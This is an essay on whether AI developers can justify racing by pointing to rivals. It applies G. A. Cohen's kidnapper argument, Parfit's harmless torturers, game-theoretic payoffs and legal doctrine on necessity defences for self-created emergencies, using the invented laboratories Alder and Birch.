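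Towards the end of 1944, American investigators learned from papers captured in Strasbourg that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but almost none of his colleagues followed him, and the work did not slow down. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, although Szilard and about 70 other scientists had petitioned for restraint. The Soviet Union, which had no serious nuclear programme during the war, tested its own bomb in 1949 with the help of extensive spying on the American programme.

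The "missile gap" was a later mistake of the same kind. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither Report, written for President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead. By the summer of 1958, according to Ellsberg, secret estimates predicted several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade. Ellsberg was then at RAND, where he and his colleagues believed they were trying to prevent a surprise attack that could destroy most American bombers. He and another young analyst didn't join the pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect it.

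In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials made clear in public that October that they knew this, but the United States kept building. By 1967 it had more than a thousand of the missiles, and the Soviets had begun a large build-up of their own.

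*Are you really in a race?* suggests that the fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps ten years, and that the supposed missile gap brought intercontinental missiles forward by about five. These figures are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The paper also selects cases in which governments overestimated their rivals. As it acknowledges, governments have sometimes underestimated them too. American officials, for example, expected the Soviet bomb to take about a decade. A government that always assumed the rival it feared was imaginary would eventually be badly wrong.

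The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, when Germany had the scientists and had not yet decided whether to build one. It was out of date by the middle of 1942, but the Americans took more than two years to find out. AI companies can judge their rivals more easily in one respect, because anyone can test the models their rivals release. The competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is clearly real. But testing those models reveals little about what a rival is planning or would do if others slowed down, which is what the Americans got wrong about Germany and the Soviet Union.

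In both cases, good information came too late to change much. By the time the original fear turned out to be false, each programme had a budget, a large staff and other uses for what it was building. An American discovery that China wasn't racing could come just as late, and the companies would still have at stake the trillions of dollars a year that Amodei describes as the obstacle to restraint.

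## Does an argument lose force when the speaker makes its premise true?

G. A. Cohen's *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991) uses the example of a kidnapper to show how an argument changes when the speaker makes its premise true. The kidnapper tells a couple to pay because otherwise they will never see their child again. This may be good advice, but they would still be right to despise him for it. Cohen, a philosopher, was writing about taxes on the rich. AI developers who cite the race as their reason for hurrying have a similar problem, since they are the ones racing.

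### The kidnapper's argument

Suppose a police officer is advising the parents. Her argument might run like this.

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. This kidnapper will return the child only if its parents pay him.
3. So they should pay him.

Then the kidnapper rings up and makes the argument himself.

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. I will return your child only if you pay me.
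3. So you should pay me.

Both versions rely on the same principle and the same fact, so if the officer's premises are true, the kidnapper's are too, and his conclusion follows just as well. (Cohen sets aside the reasons against paying, such as the risk of encouraging other kidnappers.) The parents may have every reason to pay. The kidnapper's call may even help them, because until then they didn't know how to get their child back.

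The parents can ask the kidnapper why he won't return the child for nothing, but it would make no sense to ask the officer that. The second premise, that the child won't be returned without payment, is true only because the kidnapper has decided to make it true, and he can't justify that decision. So he can't use the argument to justify the payment, although the officer can.

In *Justice for we but not for me* (2009), a commentary on Cohen, John Holbo describes the same distinction as one between what is prudent and what is just. It may be prudent to pay the kidnapper, and even to have a general policy of paying, but the kidnapper still can't claim that justice requires it. Holbo adds that publicising such a policy might be unwise, since doing so would encourage would-be criminals. A government that relaxed its safety rules whenever a developer pointed to a rival would have much the same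 problem, because every developer would gain by having a rival to point to.

### The interpersonal test

Cohen's real target was an argument about income tax. In 1988 the British government cut the top rate from 60 to 40 percent. Supporters of the cut said that talented people work harder when they keep more of their pay, and that the poor end up better off as a result. Cohen accepts both claims for the sake of argument and imagines well-paid managers explaining them to people who can't afford to heat their homes. If our taxes go up, the managers say, we will work less and you will be worse off, so you should want our taxes to stay low.

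A poor person can ask the managers why they would work less if taxed at 60 percent, since they would still be much richer than she is if they paid the tax and worked as hard as before. They can't answer that the inequality is necessary to help the poor, because it is necessary only because they have decided to work less, and she is asking them to justify that decision.

Cohen develops this into the interpersonal test, which an argument for a policy passes only if any member of society could use it to justify the policy to any other member. An argument fails if it works only when certain people keep quiet about their part in making its premise true. Cohen connects the test with comprehensive justification. "We should do A because they will do B" may justify doing A, but it justifies A comprehensively only if they can also justify doing B.

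A policy can be right without a comprehensive justification. Cohen points out that punishing criminals to deter crime lacks one, since the punishments would be unnecessary if people behaved as they should. A failed test reveals a fault in how people relate to one another. Those who won't explain themselves are in effect asking everyone else to treat them like Martians, whose behaviour others can predict and prepare for but can't discuss with them.

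People sometimes accept an argument that takes a group's behaviour as given without asking the group to justify it. Harold Wilson's British government defended some of its economic policies by citing what Swiss bankers, the "gnomes of Zurich", would otherwise do, and nobody expected the bankers to justify themselves to British voters. But British academics who argue for higher pay because academics will otherwise go abroad are talking about themselves, and Cohen notices that many of them avoid the word "we". American officials discuss Chinese developers much as Wilson's government discussed the bankers. An American developer who tells an American audience that the race will go on regardless is more like the academics, because the developer is part of the race.

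Cohen doesn't conclude that the poor must reject the managers' offer. They might reasonably take it because they need the money, or refuse it, as strikers sometimes hold out for longer than any pay rise could be worth to them. Refusing to walk around a mountain out of anger at it would be silly, because a mountain can't act differently. The rich and AI developers can act differently and can be asked to justify their choices, which isn't true of the carbon dioxide already in the air.

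### Replies on behalf of the rich

The managers might say that they can't work as hard at the higher rate. Cohen agrees that if this were true, they wouldn't be making their premise true in the way that matters. He doubts it, but the philosopher Samuel Scheffler objected that some people can do their best only under certain conditions, like a runner who needs competition to reach his fastest times. Cohen accepted that he hadn't ruled out that some people need rewards in this way. A chief executive might similarly say that the board would dismiss her if she slowed down. That could excuse her but not the company, because the board is part of the company.

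Scheffler also suggested that the rich might tell the poor, "You would do the same in our position." Cohen replies that a slave needn't be impressed when his master says, "You would have kept slaves too if you had been born to it." This is at most a prediction about what the slave would do, and it doesn't justify slavery. Cohen accepts that people may pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent, even if the badly off do somewhat less well as a result. He only denies that such a modest right could justify the contrast between luxury and poverty in the Britain of his day.

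Estlund (1998) argues in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls* that this concession commits Cohen to several more. If people may favour themselves, they may surely also favour those they love, meet their other moral obligations and pursue other morally worthwhile aims. Estlund imagines Paul, who earns $30,000 a year running a small restaurant and would love to be a doctor in a poor area. He won't do it for less than $100,000, because only that much would let his brother Peter, who has run their household for years, become a musician. Paul isn't greedy, and it would be unfair to Peter if Paul pursued his own dream and left him to do the housework. Yet Paul's demand produces the kind of inequality Cohen objects to.

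Cohen can answer that such permissions have limits. According to Bertram (2009), in *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)*, Cohen still held in a 2008 book that people may favour themselves to some degree, but that capitalist inequalities go far beyond what this allows. Estlund thinks this is the wrong comparison, because the question is how much inequality would remain in a society whose members already took justice seriously. He agrees that the permissions are limited and don't excuse unrestrained selfishness. So Cohen and Estlund disagree mainly about how much the permissions allow, which Estlund says is hard to determine.

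Estlund's criticism matters for AI because developers often give moral reasons for hurrying. A director who cuts her tests because she fears a careless rival isn't holding out for a higher salary, and if her reason is good enough, she can answer the question that the managers couldn't. But Paul only declines to help people he hasn't harmed, while the director would be exposing the public to danger, and a moral aim has to be much weightier to permit that.

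A different worry Bertram raises is that in a society of many millions, it doesn't seem obviously wrong for one person to describe people's responses to taxes as an external fact. Matt Steinglass, commenting on Bertram's post, adds that people don't have simple control over their future behaviour, least of all as a class. A recovering alcoholic who begs his wife to stop buying wine because he knows he would drink it isn't blackmailing her.

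Bertram suggests Cohen would reply that this takes people's attitudes as fixed, when the question was what attitudes they would have in a just society. He also allows that tax breaks might still be right as a compromise between justice and other values. With AI, the appeal to size is much weaker because only a handful of companies are involved and each watches the others individually.

The alcoholic predicts his own bad behaviour to get help preventing it. A developer does the same when it says it can't resist the race and asks for a law that would bind both it and its rivals. A developer who cites the race as a reason not to have such a law is more like an alcoholic who tells his wife that hiding the bottle is pointless because he'll drink anyway.

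### The race argument, said aloud

An outsider, perhaps a newspaper columnist, might make the race argument like this.

1. The first powerful AI should come from people who take care over it.
2. The other laboratories won't slow down, so if a careful laboratory does, a careless one will get there first.
3. So the careful laboratory shouldn't slow down.

Now suppose that all the laboratories hold a joint press conference.

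1. The first powerful AI should come from people who take care over it.
2. We won't slow down for one another, so none of us will have time to take care.
3. So you should let us build it without taking care.

This argument fails Cohen's test as badly as the kidnapper's does. If a reporter asked the developers why they don't all slow down, they couldn't answer that the race leaves them no choice, because the race consists of their own decisions to keep going. If a foreign laboratory had stayed away from the press conference, they could point to it as a partial answer, but that would justify only the speed needed to keep up with it. Cohen gives a similar example, in which a rich man is asked why the rich demand so much and answers that it has nothing to do with him and that they simply do. A bystander could fairly give that answer, but it is incoherent from someone who is one of the rich.

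Laboratories don't hold such press conferences, and each speaks only for itself. When the director of Alder, one of the two invented laboratories from earlier, says that Birch will be first unless Alder hurries, her second premise is about Birch. Birch's director makes that premise true, whereas the kidnapper makes his own premise true. When Birch's director says the same about Alder, Alder's director makes his premise true. Each director sounds like the police officer, who reports what somebody else has decided to do.

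The argument sounds different when developers make it to each other. In one of Cohen's examples, Soviet generals tell the leaders of Lithuania's independence movement to give up, because otherwise the army will intervene and there will be bloodshed. The Lithuanians can tell the generals not to intervene, because the movement will press on regardless and there will be bloodshed. Each side is citing its own intentions, so the other can ask it to justify them. If the director of one developer, Alder, warned a rival, Birch, that she would match any early release, she would be arguing as the generals do. It is only when she talks to the public about Birch that she seems to have no intentions of her own to defend.

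Cohen's demand for justification applies to anyone who "helps to make" a premise true, so the director can't entirely escape it by pointing to Birch. How much she has to justify depends on how far her own conduct has changed her rival's plans. Birch planned to release in month 36 and brought the date forward to month 28 only because Alder was hurrying, so the director has to answer for most of those eight months. If her only rival were Cedar, which will release in month 26 whatever anyone else does, she could cite that date as freely as the columnist. A small laboratory that nobody watches could cite its rivals' dates just as freely.

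Gardiner raises a similar worry about governments that plan for an emergency caused by their own failure, and courts face a version of the problem when defendants plead an emergency they helped create. In each case the emergency may be real, and the difficulty is deciding what those who helped cause it can justify by appealing to it.

### Twenty months or twenty-four

A developer could reply that it bears little responsibility for the urgency, because others would do the same work almost as soon if it stopped. This claim of replaceability is best expressed as a number. Suppose a dangerous new capability will arrive in 20 months with the developer in the field and in 24 months without it. The developer can attribute the 24-month timeline to others, but it has to justify shortening that timeline by four months.

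Four months may matter a lot or not at all, depending on how long the public needs to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the new capability could be used to attack.

| Time needed to prepare | With the developer (month 20) | Without it (month 24) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Ready 2 months early | Ready 6 months early |
| 22 months | 2 months too late | Ready 2 months early |
| 30 months | 10 months too late | 6 months too late |

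If preparation takes 22 months, it would be finished in time without the developer but not with it, even though the developer has shortened the wait by only a sixth. If preparation takes 18 months, it is finished in time either way, so the developer does no harm of this kind.

The figure of 24 months also applies only if the developer leaves now. If it had never existed, the capability might have been 36 months away today. Others can now replace the developer so quickly partly because it published methods, trained staff who later moved to rivals, and showed investors that the work would be profitable. It can't take any of that back, so leaving today would delay the capability by only four months. But a developer that became replaceable by teaching its rivals shouldn't claim that their progress would have happened without it.

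Another difficulty is that every developer can make the same calculation. Suppose there are three similar developers, and the capability arrives in month 20 if they all continue, in month 24 if only one leaves, and in month 60 if they all leave. Each developer counts only the four months by which its own participation speeds up the arrival, for a total of 12. Together, however, they bring the capability forward by 40 months, so their separate estimates leave out 28 of those months.

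### Harmful only together

Cohen faces the same difficulty with the rich, since no single manager makes it true that the poor will suffer if taxes rise. He answers by imagining a large band of kidnappers. Any one of them could truthfully say that the child would remain a captive even if he changed his mind. But if he tells the parents that paying "us" is the only way to get their child back, he can't justify his part in it by saying that the others could manage without him. Cohen allows that this kidnapper may be less responsible than one working alone, but the kidnapper can't say that the result has nothing to do with him.

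In support, Cohen cites the "harmless torturers" from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that slightly increases the electric current running through a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that any one torturer makes, yet the torturers together cause terrible pain. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Cohen adds that the members of such a group needn't be organised, and AI developers mostly aren't.

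The 28 months were lost in roughly this way, through the developers' combined actions. No developer could have prevented the loss by quitting on its own, so it would be wrong to blame any one of them as if it could have. But each can be asked what it has done to get them all to slow down. If others would take its place, a developer has good reason to think that stopping alone would achieve little, but that gives it no reason to refuse to stop if the others would too.

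The comparison with the torturers is unfair to some developers. The torturers do their victims no good, whereas a careful developer claims to be making the technology safer. A closer parallel is a torturer who keeps his job so that he can try to lower the current. If he lowers it by more than his own button raises it, his victims should want him to stay.

### Professor Procrastinate

People can also treat their own future conduct as a fixed fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version of the standard example to Holly Smith, in 1978. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and end up with a second-rate job. But if she agrees, she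 will in fact never get round to it, and the student will get no job.

Possibilists think she ought to agree, because the best thing she can do is agree and then write the review. Actualists think she ought to decline, because they judge each option by what she would actually do after choosing it. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) defends the actualist view.

In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter say that Procrastinate ought to decline the review, but also that she ought to agree and then write it, so their actualism doesn't let her use her own laziness as an excuse. She can't both decline and agree, but they argue that she can still do everything she ought. She ought to decline only because she wouldn't write the review, and whether she writes it is up to her. If she agreed and wrote it, that reason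 for declining would be gone. According to another passage, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), what she ought to do depends on which set of options one is asking about.

Suppose a regulator asks Alder to promise twelve months of testing, and the director knows the company would break the promise as soon as Birch looked close to finishing. An actualist might well advise her not to promise, especially if the regulator would rely on her word and drop other precautions. But she still ought to promise the twelve months and then complete them, which the company can do. The fact that Alder would break its promise may be a good reason for other people not to trust it, but it doesn't justify Alder in cutting its tests.

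Actualism also challenges the case for founding a more careful laboratory. Someone who founds one because it could be more careful than the others reasons as a possibilist. An actualist would ask how careful it will be when a rival is about to overtake it. Altman proposed OpenAI in 2015 on the grounds that AI would be in better hands there than at Google. Seven years later, the company reportedly rushed out a chatbot after hearing that Anthropic had one.

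### The case for staying in

A careful developer can best defend staying in the race by admitting that its presence leaves four months less to prepare. Suppose that without this developer the capability would arrive in month 24 with a 10 percent chance of disaster, and that losing the four months adds one percentage point. But the developer also finds faults that others would have missed, its rivals copy its safety methods, and lawmakers can cite its practices when a competitor says that some precaution is impossible. If these benefits lower the risk by three points, the chance of disaster falls to 8 percent, and the public is better off with the developer in the race.

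If the public asked such a developer why it contributes to the rush, it could answer without embarrassment that the alternative is more dangerous for them, and it could show how it reached that view. It would pass Cohen's test because it could answer the kind of question he thinks the rich can't.

Some of the benefits may also require a developer to be near the front. Anthropic has long argued that safety researchers need powerful systems to study. *Against racing to AGI* opposes racing but acknowledges another reason, that such systems might do some of the safety research themselves. A developer that left the field would lose both benefits or depend on rivals for access.

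The first of the case's two weak points is its assumption that others could easily replace the developer's contribution to speed but not its contribution to safety. That is possible, since many people can train large models and perhaps fewer will hold one back. But if others would also quickly take over its safety work, its presence doesn't take away three points, and may no longer justify the loss of four months.

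Also, nobody has measured these numbers, and the developer is a poor judge of them. Alder and Birch each trusted themselves more than the other, so both would have assigned a high number to their own care. If the three points and the one point were swapped, the same argument would imply that the developer should leave.

Even at its best, this argument supports staying in the field but not going as fast as possible. If most of the benefit comes from being close enough to the front to study powerful systems, a careful developer might get it while deliberately staying a few months behind, so the developer needs a separate reason to try to lead.

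### Other options than racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racer as someone whose main aim in developing AI is to reach artificial general intelligence before anyone else. They focus mostly on states and argue that racing is bad even for the state that does it.

They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. If neither side races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gets 2. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and they then revise the numbers in three steps.

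- **Both race:** down from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely.
- **One races alone:** down from 4 to 3, because a lead may not let the winner dominate the loser.
- **Neither races:** up from 3 to 5, because cooperation has benefits of its own.

The result is an assurance game, so trust could be enough to stop the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the payoffs matters. They chose the payoffs themselves, so the game only illustrates their conclusion, and the support for it has to come from their reasons for each step.

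Their reasons for the first step are also reasons to doubt part of the case for staying in the race. They list five kinds of catastrophe, and technical research alone could prevent only one, a takeover by AI systems that don't do what people intended. The others include a preventive war against whoever seems about to win, and a gradual transfer of power to AI that nobody chooses as a whole. Preventing those takes laws, treaties and public debate, which nobody can speed up much. Powerful systems help safety researchers, but if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long with each generation before the next replaces it. And testing a system for dangers achieves little if its developer is under too much pressure to hold it back when the tests go badly.

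On the second step, they point out that a rival could steal the leading system or sabotage the data centres that run it. A lead of a few months might also be too small to matter militarily. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could produce a larger lead, but it would also raise the chance that nobody stays in control of the result.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss two alternatives to racing. States could deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. That might buy time, but it could also end in war, and it would stop working once better algorithms made large data centres unnecessary. They are unsure whether it is worth the risk. They are much more confident about cooperation, which could mean agreed safety tests, shared research or a joint decision not to build certain systems. The parties would need ways to check on one another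 and penalties severe enough to deter cheating. They don't estimate how likely governments are to agree to any of this.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on the hardest case, in which a state is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic because each side's conduct affects the other's. That holds for Birch but not for Cedar, so their argument is much weaker against a developer who really does face a rival like Cedar. They also wrote in 2025 that a race between states hadn't yet begun, citing China's apparent lack of interest in one. Even if they were right about states, the companies are plainly racing by now.

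A company can't sign a treaty or impose sanctions, but it has smaller versions of the same options. It can share safety methods with its competitors, let outsiders inspect its work, ask the government for rules that bind them all, and promise publicly to slow down if named rivals do. A developer who hasn't seriously tried these can't yet claim that racing is the lesser evil, because that claim is true only if there is no better option.

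### Why hypocrisy refutes nothing

Cohen accepts what the rich say about taxes for the sake of argument, but objects to their using it as a justification. His criticism differs from the charge of hypocrisy, which is often as far as critics of AI developers go. Those critics suggest that nobody need take developers seriously if they say AI is dangerous and build it anyway.

In one of his examples, a crowd of people throw their burger boxes into the gutter while complaining that the city doesn't clean its streets. Their indignation is absurd, but the street is still dirty, and the cleaning service may well be as bad as they say. A newcomer to the city could make the same complaint and deserve a proper answer. Similarly, if a developer's warning is false, critics should be able to say what is wrong with it without mentioning who gave it.

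Hypocrisy does affect what a speaker may demand of others. In Cohen's example, a boss who routinely evades tax lectures an employee for taking small sums from the petty cash. The employee needn't listen respectfully, but he still shouldn't have taken the money. Birch's director might likewise resent it if Alder's director told him to slow down, but he would be foolish to conclude from her bad example that his own untested system was safe.

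A developer could also end its hypocrisy by dropping its warnings and racing as before, but the public would be in the same danger and would know less about it.

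## How does the law treat people who plead an emergency they caused?

Someone accused of breaking the law can sometimes plead necessity, the defence that an emergency left them no better option. If a man destroys a neighbour's house to stop a fire from reaching the rest of the town, a court may acquit him because he prevented a much greater harm. The defence resembles an emergency argument because the defendant must point to a serious danger and show that he had no better way to avoid it.

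Lawmakers and judges disagree a great deal about how to treat a defendant who helped to cause the danger. The rules and cases discussed here were not about AI companies. Building AI quickly is mostly legal, so a developer usually has no charge to answer. Applying these rules to an AI race is therefore only a comparison and doesn't predict what a court would decide.

### States that helped to cause the emergency

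In international law, a state can plead necessity after breaking a treaty or other obligation. The usual statement of the rule is Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2001), which legal experts drafted for the United Nations. The state must show that breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". It must not have seriously damaged an essential interest of the other states concerned. Under paragraph 2(b), it can't plead necessity if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

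Paragraph 2(b) doesn't mention fault or set a minimum contribution. Read literally, it would deny the defence to a state that had contributed slightly and innocently. Under the Commission's more lenient commentary, a state loses the defence only if its contribution was substantial rather than incidental or peripheral.

Hungary tested the rule in a dispute over dams and locks on the Danube, which it had agreed in 1977 to build with Czechoslovakia. It suspended its part of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, pleading a state of ecological necessity. In the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice accepted that a state's natural environment could be an essential interest. But it found the dangers too uncertain and thought Hungary had other ways of dealing with them.

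They added that Hungary would have lost even if the emergency had been real, because its own acts or omissions had helped cause it. Hungary had signed the treaty with the knowledge available at the time. It asked to slow the work down in 1983, then asked to speed it up in 1989, three months before suspending it.

A developer judged in the same way would have to answer for what it failed to do as well as its speed. For example, it might have opposed the common rules it says the industry needs, or never asked for them. It would also have to explain what it knew when it joined the race. Several founders of AI companies were warning about such a race at the time.

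The judges were less strict about timing, saying that a distant danger could still be imminent if it was certain and inevitable. Amodei's deadline of a year or two would therefore not be too far away to count. He would have more trouble showing that the danger is certain, since it depends on what his rivals decide.

After Argentina's financial collapse of 2001–02, the main difficulty became deciding how much a state had contributed to its own emergency. American investors had put money into Argentine gas companies whose prices were tied to the dollar. An emergency law ended that link in January 2002, and the peso soon lost most of its value. Investors then brought claims through ICSID, the World Bank's centre for settling investment disputes.

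In ICSID's *CMS Gas Transmission Company v. Argentine Republic* (2005), the arbitrators rejected Argentina's plea of necessity because its government's policies had contributed substantially to the crisis, although events abroad had made it worse. They ordered Argentina to pay about $133 million. A year later, the tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* considered the same crisis and emergency law but found no serious evidence that Argentina had contributed. It excused Argentina from liability for a period of nearly 17 months. One arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both tribunals and had also been a judge in Hungary's case.

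The LG&E tribunal relied mainly on an emergency clause in the investment treaty, but held that Article 25 supported its conclusion. It also expected the investors to prove that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, which critics thought misplaced the burden of proof. Tribunals are still deciding claims over the crisis. Law360's *Tribunal Awards $730M To Investor, Rejects Argentina's Economic Crisis Defense* (2025) covers a 23-year-old claim about electricity plants.

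Read literally, Article 25 would deny the plea to a developer that had sped up its rivals by a week. If the contribution has to be substantial, a leading developer would probably still lose, but a small latecomer might not. A developer that brings a dangerous capability forward from month 24 to month 20 is a harder case. Like Argentina, it could argue that most of the causes lay elsewhere, and two careful tribunals might well disagree.

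The outcome could then depend on who bears the burden of proof. Most of the evidence about why a company hurried is in its own files, so critics who had to prove that the company helped cause the emergency would often fail. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's founding came out only because Musk sued.

The CMS arbitrators traced the harmful policies back through several Argentine governments. A state answers for its earlier governments, and by the same reasoning a company couldn't excuse itself because its present chief executive arrived after the race began. This is harsher than Svoboda's view of climate, which holds that a later generation doesn't inherit the blame for an earlier one's emissions.

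### The driver and the forest fire

Fault matters more in American criminal law. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, uses the example of a driver whose camper has a defective muffler that starts a forest fire. The driver burns a strip of land as a firebreak to limit the damage. Suppose the strip is part of someone else's field, burning it saves a town, and prosecutors charge him with arson.

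His defence depends on where he is. Colorado allows it only if the emergency arose through "no conduct of the actor", so he would lose it even if he couldn't have known about the muffler. In New York he would lose it only if he was at fault for the emergency.

The Model Penal Code, published by the American Law Institute in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, has a more elaborate rule. Under section 3.02(2), a person who recklessly or negligently caused the situation loses the defence only against charges that require no more than that degree of fault. (Roughly, a reckless person knowingly takes a serious risk, while a negligent one fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would notice.) The drafters didn't want courts to convict a merely careless person of an intentional crime.

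On Robinson's reading of the three rules, the driver's chances are as follows.

| How he started the forest fire | Colorado | New York | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fault | No defence | Defence | Defence |
| Negligently | No defence | No defence | Defence, except to charges based on negligence |
| Recklessly | No defence | No defence | Defence, except to charges based on recklessness or negligence |
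| On purpose | No defence | No defence | Apparently a defence |

The last result is absurd, and Robinson thinks it may be an oversight. The drafters were so focused on protecting careless people that they said nothing about someone who starts the fire deliberately.

He also finds it unclear whether the driver must have been careless in keeping a bad muffler or in not realising that it could throw a spark, start a fire and threaten a town. The driver could easily be at fault for the first but not the second.

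The same difficulty arises with Alder's director. She hurried because of a rumour about Birch that she couldn't check, Birch hurried in response, and by month 28 she really was behind. If deliberately releasing an AI system without a year of testing were a crime, and recklessly endangering the public were a lesser one, she would have no defence to either charge in Colorado. In New York she would have to show that she wasn't at fault. Under the Code, if she was reckless in starting the race, she would keep her defence to the first charge but lose it for the second.

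But she may have had good reason to believe the rumour and still have ignored an obvious risk that Birch would react. Or she may have expected Birch to react without imagining that both laboratories would release untested systems. The Code doesn't make clear which of these would count against her.

The Code applies the same limit to people who mistakenly believe their action is necessary. According to *Justification*, an encyclopedia entry that reprints the section, the limit covers those who were reckless or negligent in "appraising the necessity" for what they did. Anyone who overestimates competitors on principle, as Musk recommended in 2016, would have trouble with this limit, because a person who deliberately assumes the worst about a rival can't easily claim to have judged the danger carefully.

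The Code has had less influence on the law than on legal scholars. Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, found that the federal government and most states had refused to enact any general necessity defence, and that the states with one had restricted it considerably. He describes the Code's version as bad law almost everywhere. In Hawaii, one of the exceptions, the *Choice of evils* section of the Revised Statutes follows the Code closely but requires the harm to be imminent.

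### Answering for the earlier act

Robinson objects to removing the defence at all. Once a fire threatens a town, everyone should want the driver to burn the strip, however the fire started. If the driver faces a conviction for doing so, he has less reason to act, and the owner of the field could lawfully stop him. A neighbour who helped him would be justified, but he would not be, even though they did the same thing.

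He proposes that the driver keep his defence for burning the strip and answer separately for what he did earlier. The driver's punishment would depend on his state of mind at that earlier point. If he started the forest fire so that he could burn an enemy's field, he would be guilty of burning the field intentionally. If he merely knew that he might make a firebreak necessary, he would be guilty of burning it recklessly. If he had no reason to expect any of this, he would be guilty only of any offence he had already committed. The result would be the same if somebody else had to burn the strip.

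Courts have occasionally held people responsible for the earlier choice that led to an emergency. In a 1951 New Jersey case, a driver with a history of blackouts blacked out at the wheel and ran over a pedestrian. He couldn't help what he did while unconscious, but the judges held him responsible for driving when he knew he might black out.

More theorists than courts have accepted Robinson's view. Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, reports that the criminal law mostly denies the defence on the principle of "unclean hands", whereas most theorists would grant it and punish the defendant for contriving it. He notes that the theorists' approach seems odd because it makes seeking a defence an offence in itself. Alexander (2012), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, sees no puzzle, because a person can be blameless at one time and at fault at an earlier one, and courts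 need only judge each act separately. He also thinks the Model Penal Code comes close to doing this.

Judging each act separately suits the story of Alder and Birch better than removing the defence. Alder's director might be right that shorter testing was the lesser evil once Birch had chosen month 28. She would still have to answer for starting the race, just as Cohen's kidnapper can give the parents good advice and still have to justify his own conduct. If she foresaw how Birch would react, she would have to answer for Birch's missing tests as well as her own.

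But Robinson's defence is much less useful to a developer in an AI race than to the driver in the fire example. The driver starts the forest fire and later burns the strip, so a court can excuse the second act and punish the first. Alder's decision to move its release to month 27 is a response to Birch's month 28, but it also causes Birch's move to month 26 and so contributes to the next emergency. A court could accept the decision as a response and still hold the director liable for what it led Birch to do, and the same is true of every move in the series except the last.

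Robinson also assumes that burning the strip does more good than harm. A firebreak stops a fire, but an untested AI system may not prevent anything. If the system wouldn't prevent the harm, the director has no defence, whatever he or she did earlier.

Under Robinson's proposal, people could also defend the earlier act that caused the emergency. He imagines an intelligence agent who provokes an attack in order to kill a spy whose information will lead to nuclear war. Similarly, a developer might admit that it sped up the race and argue that it made the outcome safer overall. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its safety research might speed up dangerous technology. Under the Model Penal Code, knowing about a risk isn't enough to make someone reckless, because the risk must also be unjustifiable. So Anthropic would need to show that its presence in the race prevents more harm than it causes,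 and nobody has measured that.

Robinson concedes that his rules would be complicated and that proof would often be difficult, because jurors would have to work out what someone was thinking long before the harm. AI companies might be easier to judge than drivers, because their executives explain their reasons in emails and essays, sometimes years in advance.

### Police who knock

The tests so far depend on how much a person contributed to the emergency or how much they were to blame. American search law has a simpler test, which is whether they did anything unlawful.

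Police in the United States normally need a warrant to enter a home, but they can go in without one during certain emergencies, for instance if someone inside is about to destroy evidence. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kentucky v. Hollis Deshaun King* (2011), officers chasing a drug suspect through an apartment building smelled marijuana outside one of the doors. They knocked loudly and announced themselves. They heard movement, took it to be people destroying evidence, and broke in. (The man they were chasing was in a different apartment.)

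Kentucky's highest court had ruled against the police because they should have foreseen that knocking would prompt the people inside to destroy evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision 8 to 1. According to SCOTUSblog's *Kentucky v. King* (2011), officers lose the emergency exception to the warrant requirement only if they create the emergency by violating the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, or by threatening to violate it. Knocking on a door is legal, so officers who knock don't lose the exception. The Court also declined to consider whether officers had created the emergency on purpose to avoid getting a warrant.

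The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to Kentucky without deciding whether there had been an emergency. In 2012 the Kentucky court held that the state hadn't proved there was one, so the state lost even though it had won the argument about who caused the emergency.

Of the rules discussed here, this one would be the most favorable to AI developers. Training a powerful model and announcing it are legal, so a developer could cite the resulting race as an emergency even if it had foreseen, or hoped, that its rivals would panic. It would lose the excuse only if it had started the race by breaking the law or threatening to, for example by stealing a competitor's model.

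The judges' reasons don't apply very well to Alder and Birch, though. The judges pointed out that people who hear the police knock can refuse to open the door, and that those who start destroying evidence have themselves to blame. Alder's director could say the same about Birch's director, whom nobody forced to cut his tests. But cutting them would endanger a public that had no part in the decision, whereas the people behind the door faced the consequences of their own reaction.

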